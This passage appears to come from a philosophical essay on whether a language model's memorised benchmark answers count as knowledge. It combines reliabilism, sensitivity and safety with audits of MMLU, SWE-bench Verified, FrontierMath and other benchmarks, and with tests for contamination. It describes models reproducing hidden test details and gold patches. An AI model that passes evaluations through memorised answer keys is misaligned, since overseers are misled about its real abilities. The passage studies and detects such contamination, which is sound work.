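Whether copying from a key is reliable can be put in numbers. Suppose that an exam offers four options per question, and that 97 percent of the key's entries are correct. A candidate who copies the key's answer whenever it has one, and guesses otherwise, is right 97 percent of the time on questions in the key and 25 percent of the time on the rest. If the key covers a share k of the questions, the candidate's overall accuracy is

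0.97k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.25 + 0.72k.

A candidate whose answer key covers every question is right 97 percent of the time. That falls to 61 percent if the key covers half the questions, and to about 32 percent if it covers a tenth. To be right 90 percent of the time, the candidate needs a key that covers about 90 percent of the questions.

Whether the process that produced "10" is reliable depends on what one takes the process to be. This is the *generality problem*, and its best-known statement is in Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they can't be reliable or unreliable. Only a type of process can be, and these events belong to endless types, such as forming a belief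 by sight, recognizing a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the windowpane). These types range from highly reliable to hardly reliable at all.

The memorized "10" also belongs to many types.

| Description of the process | How often it gives a true answer |
|---|---|
| Answering Question 17 with the memorized 10 | 100% |
| Copying an entry from this key | 97% |
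| Answering this exam's questions, half of which are in the key | 61% |
| Answering questions about the number of primes in a range, when almost none are in the key | About 25% |

The narrowest description is useless because it makes any true answer, even a lucky guess, the product of a perfectly reliable process. The broadest would treat the key-learner's answer as no better than a guess, although the key-learner has much better grounds than a guesser. Many descriptions fall between these two, and the verdict on the key-learner changes somewhere in that range.

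Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, it must pick the relevant type on principle, since otherwise a reliabilist can choose whichever type gives the desired verdict for each belief. They compare this to saying that a horse won because it was "the suitable type" of horse, without saying what makes a horse suitable. Second, the reliability of the types it picks must plausibly match how justified the beliefs are. Third, it must stay reliabilist, so it can't sort processes by whether they are based on good or bad evidence. They looked for a solution in common sense, in science and in the context of each case, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak".

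Others are less pessimistic, or think the generality problem isn't only a problem for reliabilists. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to it, but Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, there is still no verdict on the proposed solutions.

Researchers who inspect what a model computes might find that it retrieves a stored pair for one question and works out the answer to another. This would not settle which kind of process is relevant to reliability because, as Conee and Feldman point out, a single process can belong to several scientific kinds at once. Seeing a tree is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. A model's answer can similarly be a case of both next-token prediction and retrieving a stored pair. If retrieval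 is the relevant kind, its reliability depends on everything the model has stored in this way, including pairs from datasets of deliberate mistakes. Nobody knows what percentage of all these stored pairs are true.

Experimenters can at least measure how much the description matters. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages. They worded each question 32 ways, using every combination of five small, optional changes. They measured agreement as the probability that two answers picked at random are the same. If 24 of the 32 answers give one date and 8 give another, this probability is (24/32)² + (8/32)², or 62.5 percent.

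GPT-4's answers were correct 54.4 percent of the time overall, but 90.8 percent of the time for people for whom it gave the same birth date in response to all 32 wordings of the question. So answering a question about a birth date was an unreliable process in GPT-4, while giving a birth date that stays the same however the question is worded was a fairly reliable one. A single correct answer could be an example of both processes.

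Jacomy and Borra count anything a model asserts as true as one of its beliefs, and they hold that perfect consistency is enough to rule out luck. They conclude that GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born. But Falcon-7B, which they also tested, was perfectly consistent about 20 people and right about only one of them. By their criterion it knows that person's birth date, though that answer looks much more like a fluke. A model can repeat a memorized falsehood as consistently as a memorized truth, so consistency shows only that an answer is stable.

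The model's process may also need a broader description than the key-learner's, because the key-learner can tell whether a question is in the key and so knows when they are copying and when they are guessing. Jacomy and Borra found that models often sound equally confident about dates they reliably reproduce and dates they don't. If a model doesn't treat copied answers differently from guesses, it is harder to justify counting only the copied ones. The case for judging a model by the 97 percent would be stronger if it declined to answer whenever it had nothing stored.

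Even if we settled how to describe the process, its reliability wouldn't be enough for knowledge. In a case by William Harper, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, including a ride in it that morning. At noon a bomb destroys the car, and at the same moment Jones wins another Ford in a lottery. At one o'clock Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford. His belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but he doesn't know it. Similarly, copying from the double-error key may give the right answer 97 percent of the time, but its entry for Question 17 is still right only by accident.

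### Sensitivity and the date of a treaty

Nozick's account deals better with such accidents. It replaces justification with a link between the belief and the truth. The most important part of this link is sensitivity, which means that the person would not hold the belief if it were false.

Germany and the Allies signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the negotiations could have continued into 1920. Suppose that Question 18 asks for the year, and the key-learner has memorized "1919". If the signing had taken place in 1920, the history books would give that year, the examiner would have put it in the key, and the key-learner would have memorized "1920". Their belief is sensitive because they would not have believed that the year was 1919 if it had been false.

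Someone who memorizes an answer key can track the truth indirectly, even though they would have copied whatever the key said, because a competent examiner chose the answers according to what was true. The same holds for a model that learned the treaty's date from a sound key. It doesn't hold for someone who guessed 1919, because they would have made the same guess if the treaty had been signed a year later. Nor does it hold for someone who learned the date from a key with two errors, in which the examiner misremembered the year as 1918 and the typist misread that as 1919. The date in that key is correct, but it doesn't depend reliably on when the treaty was signed.

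In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a text-only model that produces it because figures like that are common in such reports. If the sample had been different, the laboratory's figure would have changed but the model's would not. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean whatever regularly helps a system get things right.) A memorized answer from a sound answer key is closer to the laboratory's figure than to the model's plausible one, even though it too comes from a model.

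Sensitivity is too easy to satisfy for Question 17, because the answer is a *necessary truth*, one that could not have been false. On the usual treatment, "if" sentences about impossible situations are automatically true, so any belief in a true piece of arithmetic is sensitive. That includes the belief of a candidate who draws a number from a hat, gets 10 and is somehow convinced that it is the answer.

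The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick admitted that sensitivity could not be a condition on knowing necessary truths. Another of his conditions, often called *adherence*, still applies: if circumstances were slightly different and the claim were still true, the person would still believe it by the same method. Arithmetic facts are fixed, so the question is whether the method would still have given the right answer. The candidate with the hat fails, because a different draw would have given 9 or 11. The key-learner passes if the key would still have had 10 on a day when the typist was a little more tired.

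### Safety and the entries that could have been wrong

Defenders of safety ask whether the method could easily have led to a false belief. This condition is again trivial if it is applied only to the belief that there are ten primes, because that belief can't be false in any situation and so is safe no matter how anyone came to hold it. Some defenders therefore ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false answer to the same question or a similar one, and the candidate with the hat fails this test too.

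If only Question 17 counts and the examiner checked that entry carefully, the key-learner passes, and so does a model that learned the entry. If every entry counts, the result depends on whether 3 wrong entries in 100 are enough to say that copying could *easily* have led to an error. The double-error key fails either way, because it would have contained 9 if the handwriting had been slightly clearer.

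## What does it show when a model repeats a wrong answer key?

When an answer key is right, nobody can tell from the marks which students memorized it. But if the key misprints the answer to Question 17 as 11, a student who memorized the key writes 11, while one who solves the problem writes the correct answer, 10. An examiner who later discovers the misprint can go back through the papers and look for 11s.

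### Why a wrong label is better evidence than a right one

An answer is evidence of copying to the extent that copying makes it more probable than honest work does. Suppose a candidate who has the key writes down its entry 99 percent of the time, while a candidate who counts gets the correct answer, 10, 95 percent of the time and gets 11 in 2 percent of cases. If the key has 10, an answer of "10" is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, times as probable from a copier as from a counter, so it is almost no evidence of copying. If the key has 11, an answer of "11" is 0.99/0.02, or about 50, times as probable from a copier. An examiner who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that a candidate had the key should put the chance at about 10 percent after seeing a matching "10" and about 85 percent after seeing a matching "11".

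The test can detect copying even in arithmetic, where sensitivity is trivial, but passing it doesn't show knowledge. A candidate who answers 10 despite the misprint didn't copy that entry, but may still not know how to count primes. The student who was told the answer would pass, and so would a model that had memorized a corrected copy of the benchmark.

How much a match shows also depends on the mistake in the key. 143 looks prime but is 11 × 13, so honest candidates will sometimes count eleven primes and write 11. If the key had instead contained 73 because of a typo, a single match would be close to proof of copying.

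### How often keys are wrong

Gema, Leang and colleagues audited the language-model benchmark MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025). Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9 percent of the questions. After adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimate that 6.49 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

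Some of these questions have a wrong key, while others are unclear, have garbled options, or have no right option or more than one. In Virology, about a third of the sample had a wrong key. For one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the recorded answer was to send European and American army teams to West Africa.

Sometimes the source of a question had B as the answer and MMLU has C. These copying errors suit the wrong-key test because they exist only in MMLU and in whatever people have copied from it, so a model that gives C can't have learned it from the original textbook.

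Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by computer. Item response theory is a statistical method from human testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Land and Bikel gave 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models and described each model's chance of matching each key as

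P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by luck, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model would match it.

If the key is right, d should be close to 1, because stronger models match it more often. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and calculated

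Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ measures how well each version accounts for the models' answers. A positive Δℓ marks a key as suspect. This happened for 874 questions, and 81 percent of them turned out to have a wrong key or no single defensible answer. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95 percent had a wrong key.

These percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which weighed the opinions of several strong models, so they partly measure whether strong models agree with one another. If most strong models had memorized a wrong key, their answers would match it, and the question would look sound. The method is therefore most likely to miss the wrong keys that would best reveal memorization.

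Land and Bikel also found that mistakes in GSM8K turn up unchanged in later benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many variants. A model that matches a wrong key in one benchmark may have learned it from another.

Even expert-written benchmarks can have many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some corrections may not have changed an answer, but where one did, the old answer would be a good test of whether a model had seen the key. Many FrontierMath answers are so large or intricate that nobody would hit on a particular wrong one by chance. Epoch AI's account of the update does not include how many models had given the old answers. OpenAI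 funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, so models from developers without access could show how often a model gives an old answer without having seen it.

### Nine matches out of twenty

A benchmark of 500 questions with 4 percent of its labels wrong has just 20 wrong labels. Suppose a model matches 9 of them. Whether that is surprising depends on how often a model that had never seen the key would match a wrong label anyway. If that chance is p for each label, and the matches are independent, the probability of 9 or more is

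P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20−k), summed over k from 9 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 20.

| Chance of matching each wrong label honestly | Probability of 9 or more matches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00006 |
| 20% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.11 |

If a model that hasn't copied the key has a 10 percent chance of matching each wrong answer, nine matches would happen by chance about once in 17,000 tries, so copying is by far the better explanation. If that chance is 30 percent, nine matches would happen about once in nine tries, so they are weak evidence of copying.

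How strongly nine matches favor copying depends on how often the model would match the wrong labels without copying. The copying explanation that fits best gives the model a 45 percent chance of matching each wrong label. Exactly nine matches are about 3,400 times as probable under that explanation as under a 10 percent match rate without copying, but only 2.7 times as probable as under a 30 percent rate. No copying explanation that gives every label the same chance of a match can exceed 2.7 when compared with the 30 percent rate.

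The result depends mostly on p, which nobody can determine from the model's own answers. A tester could estimate it by giving the same questions to models that finished training before the benchmark came out, or to people who have never seen it. Separate estimates for each question are better, since some wrong labels are much more tempting than others. The labels also may not be independent. If a program misread one page of a textbook and shifted all its answers down a line, one leaked copy of that page would produce a run of matches.

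### How an honest candidate can match a wrong key

The candidate may make the same mistake as the examiner, as with 143. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share common human misconceptions, including some that misled examiners. A model that repeats a popular mistake isn't tracking the truth on that question, but it may never have seen the benchmark.

The question may also be ambiguous. If two options are equally defensible and the key lists one of them, an honest candidate will match it about half the time. Many of MMLU's law questions are based on American law but don't state the jurisdiction, and a candidate who assumes American law will match the key.

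A model can also learn the habits of the people who wrote the labels. The evidence is older than today's language models and comes mainly from image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten datasets of images, text and audio. They used a program to find labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, then showed each one to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, had 2,916 confirmed errors among 50,000 test pictures.

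For 1,428 of those pictures, most of the workers agreed on a better label. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on these pictures, first by the original wrong labels and then by the corrected ones. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last place to first.

The models had not trained on these pictures, so they couldn't have memorized the labels. But the labels on their training pictures had similar errors. If annotators often label tigers as cheetahs, a model trained on their labels will do the same, and it will match the wrong label on a tiger it has never seen. Larger models may be better at learning such errors. Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that developers may have chosen newer model designs based on their scores on this test set, which would favor designs that fit its errors. They don't settle which explanation is right.

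The selection method may have exaggerated the reversal. For ImageNet, the program used a model called ResNet-50 both to find suspect labels and to propose alternatives, which probably helped the similar ResNet-18 on the corrected labels. But Northcutt and colleagues saw the same trend in 13 models on a second image dataset, so the selection method is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Wrong keys and language models

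Few researchers have directly tested whether language models match wrong keys, and none of the results is clean.

Gema and colleagues compared three models' scores on sound and faulty questions in the seven MMLU subjects with the most errors. The models generally scored lower on the faulty questions, as expected if they weren't repeating memorized answers. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, however, they scored about the same or higher on the faulty questions, which Gema and colleagues suggest may be a sign of memorization.

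The law result is weak evidence because the questions assume American law without stating it. Formal Logic looks more promising, since many of its keys are plainly wrong. One key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both mean that F and L are true and C is false. But even a model that can identify both as right has to choose one, and will often choose the one in the key. The sample also had only 100 questions per subject, and probably no more than about 20 of those were faulty.

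They also report that GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all the Human Sexuality questions and 0.43 on the sound ones alone, but this gap is not reliable evidence that it earned many of its marks on faulty questions. If both scores came from the same 100 questions, at least 84 of them would have to be faulty, and even Virology had only 57. Either one of the scores is a mistake or the two come from different questions.

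The clearest case of a model matching wrong labels comes from Land and Bikel and involves a reward model. A reward model scores other models' answers, and developers use the scores in training. Some benchmarks test reward models by giving them two or more answers to a prompt, one of which the key marks as best. These keys can be badly wrong. In one case, the answer marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

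Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with high scores on one of these benchmarks, matched 78 percent of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models. Skywork's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have included benchmark questions. They may also have tuned the model to do well on this kind of benchmark, either directly or through their choice of data. The models' answers alone aren't enough to determine which happened. On factual multiple-choice questions, the reward models did not match wrong labels unusually often.

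The 38 percent figure for the other reward models shows how often a model can match wrong labels without having memorized them. Most of these questions have two options, so a model that fails to pick the better answer matches the wrong label. At that rate, a model would match 9 or more of 20 wrong labels about a third of the time.

### A case where models moved with the correction

The main evidence on the other side comes from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026). Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing from a list the dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. The standard benchmark dates from 2017, and another team published corrected labels for it in 2022.

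Philippov and colleagues picked out 363 suspicious items from the 2022 version and had three professional lexicographers review them independently, without seeing the existing labels. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. This changed 211 labels, and the team dropped 56 items that the lexicographers could not answer or agree on. For example, one sentence was about American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned "fields". Its label changed from the sense of land cleared of trees to the sense that covers oil fields.

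A model that had memorized the old labels should keep giving them, and so score lower against the new ones. Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers against both sets.

| System | Wrong by the old label, right by the new | Right by the old label, wrong by the new | Same mark under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 19 |
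| BEM | 95 | 79 | 37 |

The third column tests whether a model repeats wrong labels. GPT-5.5 matched only 5 of the 211 labels that the lexicographers rejected, or 2 percent. It also can't have memorized the new labels, which did not exist when it was trained. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the leading models' agreement with the lexicographers reflects competence, but they call this evidence rather than proof.

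For GPT-5.5, the evidence is much weaker than it looks in the table. The lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with its label. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong label, it would have agreed with that label, and nobody would have reviewed the item. This selection removed nearly all the cases in which GPT-5.5 could have failed the test.

Claude Fable 5 provides better evidence because it came out after the selection and so had no part in it. It matched 17 of the 211 wrong labels (8 percent). But leading models tend to give the same answers, so Claude was likely to dispute the labels that GPT-5.5 disputed. A fair test would have lexicographers review a random sample of the remaining 4,554 items. Philippov and colleagues instead counted how many of those items had labels that five other families of models unanimously rejected, and found 16.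 This method can't reveal a wrong label that all the models have memorized, because none of them would reject it.

The earlier correction offers a test without this selection problem. When Philippov and colleagues switched from the 2017 labels to the 2022 ones, GPT-5.5's score rose from 85.4 to 91.8 percent, so it can't have been repeating the 2017 labels on every question. But it could have memorized the 2022 labels, which were public well before its release.

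ConSeC and BEM, two older, specialized systems, each matched 79 of the 211 wrong labels, or 37 percent. They could have done this without seeing the test. Both learned from SemCor, a different collection of text in which people had labeled words with senses from the same dictionary, so they may have picked up the annotators' habits, as the image models seem to have done. When Philippov and colleagues had modern language models relabel SemCor and retrained the older systems on the new labels, the systems' scores rose by several points on tests that had not been relabeled.

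Even the leading models sometimes match an old label that the lexicographers rejected. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", three leading models agreed with the old label that "negotiation" meant a discussion intended to produce an agreement, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. The models' reading is natural enough that they could have chosen it without having seen the old label. The lexicographers often disagreed about such fine distinctions, and all three chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items. The wrong-key test works best where everyone can agree that the key is wrong, as in arithmetic.

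### Hidden tests that ask for more than the question does

An answer key can also be impossible to match by honest work even if it isn't false. For example, Singh's registry values were chosen so that nothing in the task pointed to them. In February 2026, OpenAI described similar cases in a widely used programming benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the problem. It never sees the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some of these tests failed before the repair and must now pass, and others check that nothing else has broken. The gold patch is the repair that the project's own programmers made.

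OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to remove those with unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many unfair tests survived the review. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

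| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16 percent of all 500, and the tasks outside the audit may have faults too.

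One task with narrow tests asks the programmer to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who fixes the tool correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In a task with wide tests, the original programmers fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

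Passing an almost impossible task is suspicious for the same reason as matching a misprint in an answer key, because honest work would usually fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In the reasoning it wrote out before answering, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and guessed that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django introduced it in version 4.1.

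OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 tasks a model with no exposure to the benchmark would have solved, so that figure lacks a baseline, just as nine matches out of twenty does. Some unstated details are also easier to guess than others. The tests that import `get_annotation` also import `get_visibility`, and a model that follows the project's naming habits might well guess the right name without having seen it. `edit_only` is better evidence because GPT-5.2 also gave roughly the right version.

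OpenAI also looked for memorized material directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and gold patch, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much task-specific information the replies contained, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

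All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their gold patches. GPT-5.2 saw a short piece of one task's description and gave the exact condition the gold patch had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the method and the four lines another patch had changed, and quoted the programmers' comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the new text pattern the patch used to check usernames.

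These examples are hard to explain by skill, since nobody can work out the exact wording of another programmer's comment. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks had evidence this strong, so the examples don't show how much memorization raised any model's score. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Is remembering the release notes knowledge?

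OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's success with `edit_only` to information from Django's public release notes, which list the changes in each version. OpenAI treats this as contamination, but knowing release notes is a normal part of a programmer's expertise.

If the model did learn the name there, its answer tracks the truth about Django. If Django's programmers had chosen a different name, the notes would have used it and the model would presumably have learned it. The notes are also better testimony than most leaked keys, because the people who made the change wrote them to inform other programmers. GPT-5.2 also drew an inference from the information. It noted that the code it was given came from the development of version 4.1 and concluded that the parameter might not have been added yet. A programmer who remembered and reasoned this way would know something about Django, and there is a reasonable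 case for saying the same of the model.

The programmer would know when Django gained a parameter, which is different from knowing how to repair code. The task gives the model the code from before the repair and asks it to find one. Someone who remembers the repair doesn't have to find it, just as the student who was told the answer doesn't have to count the primes.

It is also unclear whether the release notes count as contamination. They don't if the word covers only text derived from the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. But this task was built from the same change that the notes describe, so the notes contain part of its answer, and a developer could remove that part only by keeping the model from learning about Django. Reciting a patch from a task's identification number is a clearer case of contamination, because the number identifies the item on the test.

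This kind of memory is useful to a programmer who works with Django every day, but it doesn't help with a newly reported bug, because nobody has written release notes for the fix yet.

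## How can recall be told apart from working out the answer?

Errors in an answer key reveal copying only on the few questions they affect. For the rest, researchers have to hide part of a question, reword it or alter what it asks, and see whether the model's answers change. No single change is conclusive, because a capable model can often guess what is missing, and a model with a good memory can recognize a question after it has been changed.

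### Completing a question from its opening

The "Jerica is" test gives a model the start of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. One problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, wrote a different question, about divisors.

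They repeated the test on other sets, including LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than both models. The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Questions | Model | Given the first 80% | Given the first 60% | Given the first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
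| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last fifth of a mathematics question is often a stock phrase, so a model that has never seen the question will sometimes complete it. Both models did this for 5 percent of the LiveMathBench questions. When 40 percent of the text was missing, neither model could complete any LiveMathBench question, but Qwen completed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 questions. This is very strong evidence that Qwen had stored those questions.

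A model's ability to complete a truncated question is weaker evidence that it memorized the answer than that it memorized the question. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen gave the correct answer 53.6 percent of the time, against 2.4 percent for Llama. But once Qwen had written out the rest of a question, it had the whole problem and could have solved it. Its replies contained coherent reasoning, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that it trained on worked solutions, but a model that recalled the question and then solved it would also produce coherent reasoning. Qwen also outperformed Llama on LiveMathBench, so it had some real skill.

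Failing the test doesn't clear a model either, since it may have trained on reworded copies of the benchmark.

Memorizing a question also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three models of about 7 billion parameters the text of each MMLU question, the benchmark's name and five examples. They counted a question as memorized if the model reproduced its answer options exactly. Each model did this for 909 to 982 of the 14,006 questions. On average, accuracy was 47.2 percent lower on the memorized questions than on the others. They conclude that rote learning is separate from acquiring a capability, and that models solve problems worse the more they memorize.

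The result challenges the assumption that models always do well on memorized questions, but the test measured only whether a model could reproduce the options, not whether it had stored which one is right. Bordt and colleagues' models, which trained on questions together with their answers, did much better on those questions. MMLU also has a subject called Moral Scenarios, with nearly 900 questions that all use the same four options. A model that had just seen five examples from that subject could copy the options without having memorized anything. If those questions make up most of the memorized group, the low accuracy may mean only that small models are bad at Moral Scenarios.

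### Filling in missing words

A related test hides a word or an answer option and asks the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used this test on six models with 513 MMLU questions and reported that 72.5 percent of the questions showed signs of memorization.

The test had two versions. One hid a wrong option, showed the model everything else, including which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. The other hid the longest substantial word in the question. The test flagged a question if the model's version of the option shared at least half its words with the original, or if the model restored the missing word exactly.

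A model can meet either condition without having memorized the question. If the hidden option is "the left ventricle" and the model writes "the left atrium", two of the three words match. If the visible options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", anyone can supply the fourth. Missing words can be just as easy to guess, as in "Vienna is the ______ of Austria".

Reddy M and Karmakar compare their results with random guessing, which they put at about 5 percent for the half-matching options and close to zero for the words. That baseline is too low, because a model that had never seen the questions could still work out some of the words from context. The right comparison is how often the same models pass on questions they can't have seen, but the paper doesn't report that rate. Without it, the 72.5 percent reflects an unknown mixture of memory and ordinary skill with language.

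Reproducing a wrong option exactly is better evidence of recall, since there are many ways to word a wrong answer. The average rate of exact reproduction was 14.2 percent, and some of those options were probably guessable too. In a separate web search, the same researchers found 13.8 percent of the questions online with their answers, but that only measures what a model could have seen.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring problem. It half-matched 76.6 percent of the hidden options, the most of any model, yet restored no option exactly and none of the 513 missing words. The other five models restored at least half of the words. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that DeepSeek-R1 stored the ideas in the questions without the wording. But DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program compared all that text with the missing words, it would find plenty of overlap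 but no exact match. The model also scored only 29.2 percent on a separate set of ordinary MMLU questions, barely better than guessing, which also suggests that the program wasn't extracting its answers properly.

### Removing the question

On a multiple-choice benchmark, a tester can delete the question and leave only the options. A model that still picks the right option can't be answering the question in the usual way.

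Many models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 models on six benchmarks. Without the questions, Qwen2-72B got more than half the answers right on four of the benchmarks, where guessing would get about a quarter right. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9 percent from the options alone and 89.2 percent with the passage.

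Cao and colleagues attribute this mainly to contamination. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on position. Replacing each question's wrong options with those from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8 to 35.3 percent, which suggests that it recognized particular sets of options. They also deliberately contaminated Llama 3 8B by training it on questions from 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU. Its score from the options alone rose from 33.3 to 62.9 percent on those subjects, but only from 32.0 to 34.4 percent on 15 others.

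That experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect, but so can other things. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that models could often choose well without seeing the question by comparing the options, much as a person might pick the one even number among three odd ones. HellaSwag is especially vulnerable to this because people wrote its right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style may reveal the answer. A model can also guess the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 70B invent a question from each set of options in ARC, a benchmark of school science, and then answer it. In 43 cases it chose the right option and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42 percent of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. Replacing the wrong options would disrupt both strategies, so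 the drop that Cao and colleagues found could have causes other than memory.

Balepur and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the question but leaving the options blank or putting the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that had memorized the letter could then do better than chance, and the four models they tested on three benchmarks hardly ever did. This is good evidence that those models, which date from 2023, had not memorized the letters, but a model that had memorized the answer's text would also do no better than chance.

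Cao and colleagues turned the option-only test into a detector. They shuffle the options four times and flag a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice. They tested it on Llama 2 7B, using 5,000 HellaSwag questions they had trained the model on and 5,000 MMLU questions they hadn't. It flagged 85 percent of the first group, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 26 percent of the second. Random guessing would produce the same rate, since the chance of at least two right answers in four independent tries at 25 percent is 26 percent. Requiring four right answers out of four cut false alarms to about 5 percent, but it also cut detections to 58 percent. The two groups also come from different benchmarks, and HellaSwag's options give away more about the answer, so the detector may partly be telling the benchmarks apart.

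### Rewording the question

If a model relies on the exact text of a question, rewording the question should lower the model's score. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite MMLU with synonyms, reordered sentences and distracting phrases. They used a program to check the meaning of the new versions and reviewed about a fifth of them by hand. Across 32 models, scores fell by an average of 2.75 percent, and the difference was statistically significant for more than 80 percent of the models.

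With so many questions, a small difference is easily significant. The researchers count the questions a model gets right only in the original wording (b) and only in the new wording (c), and calculate

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

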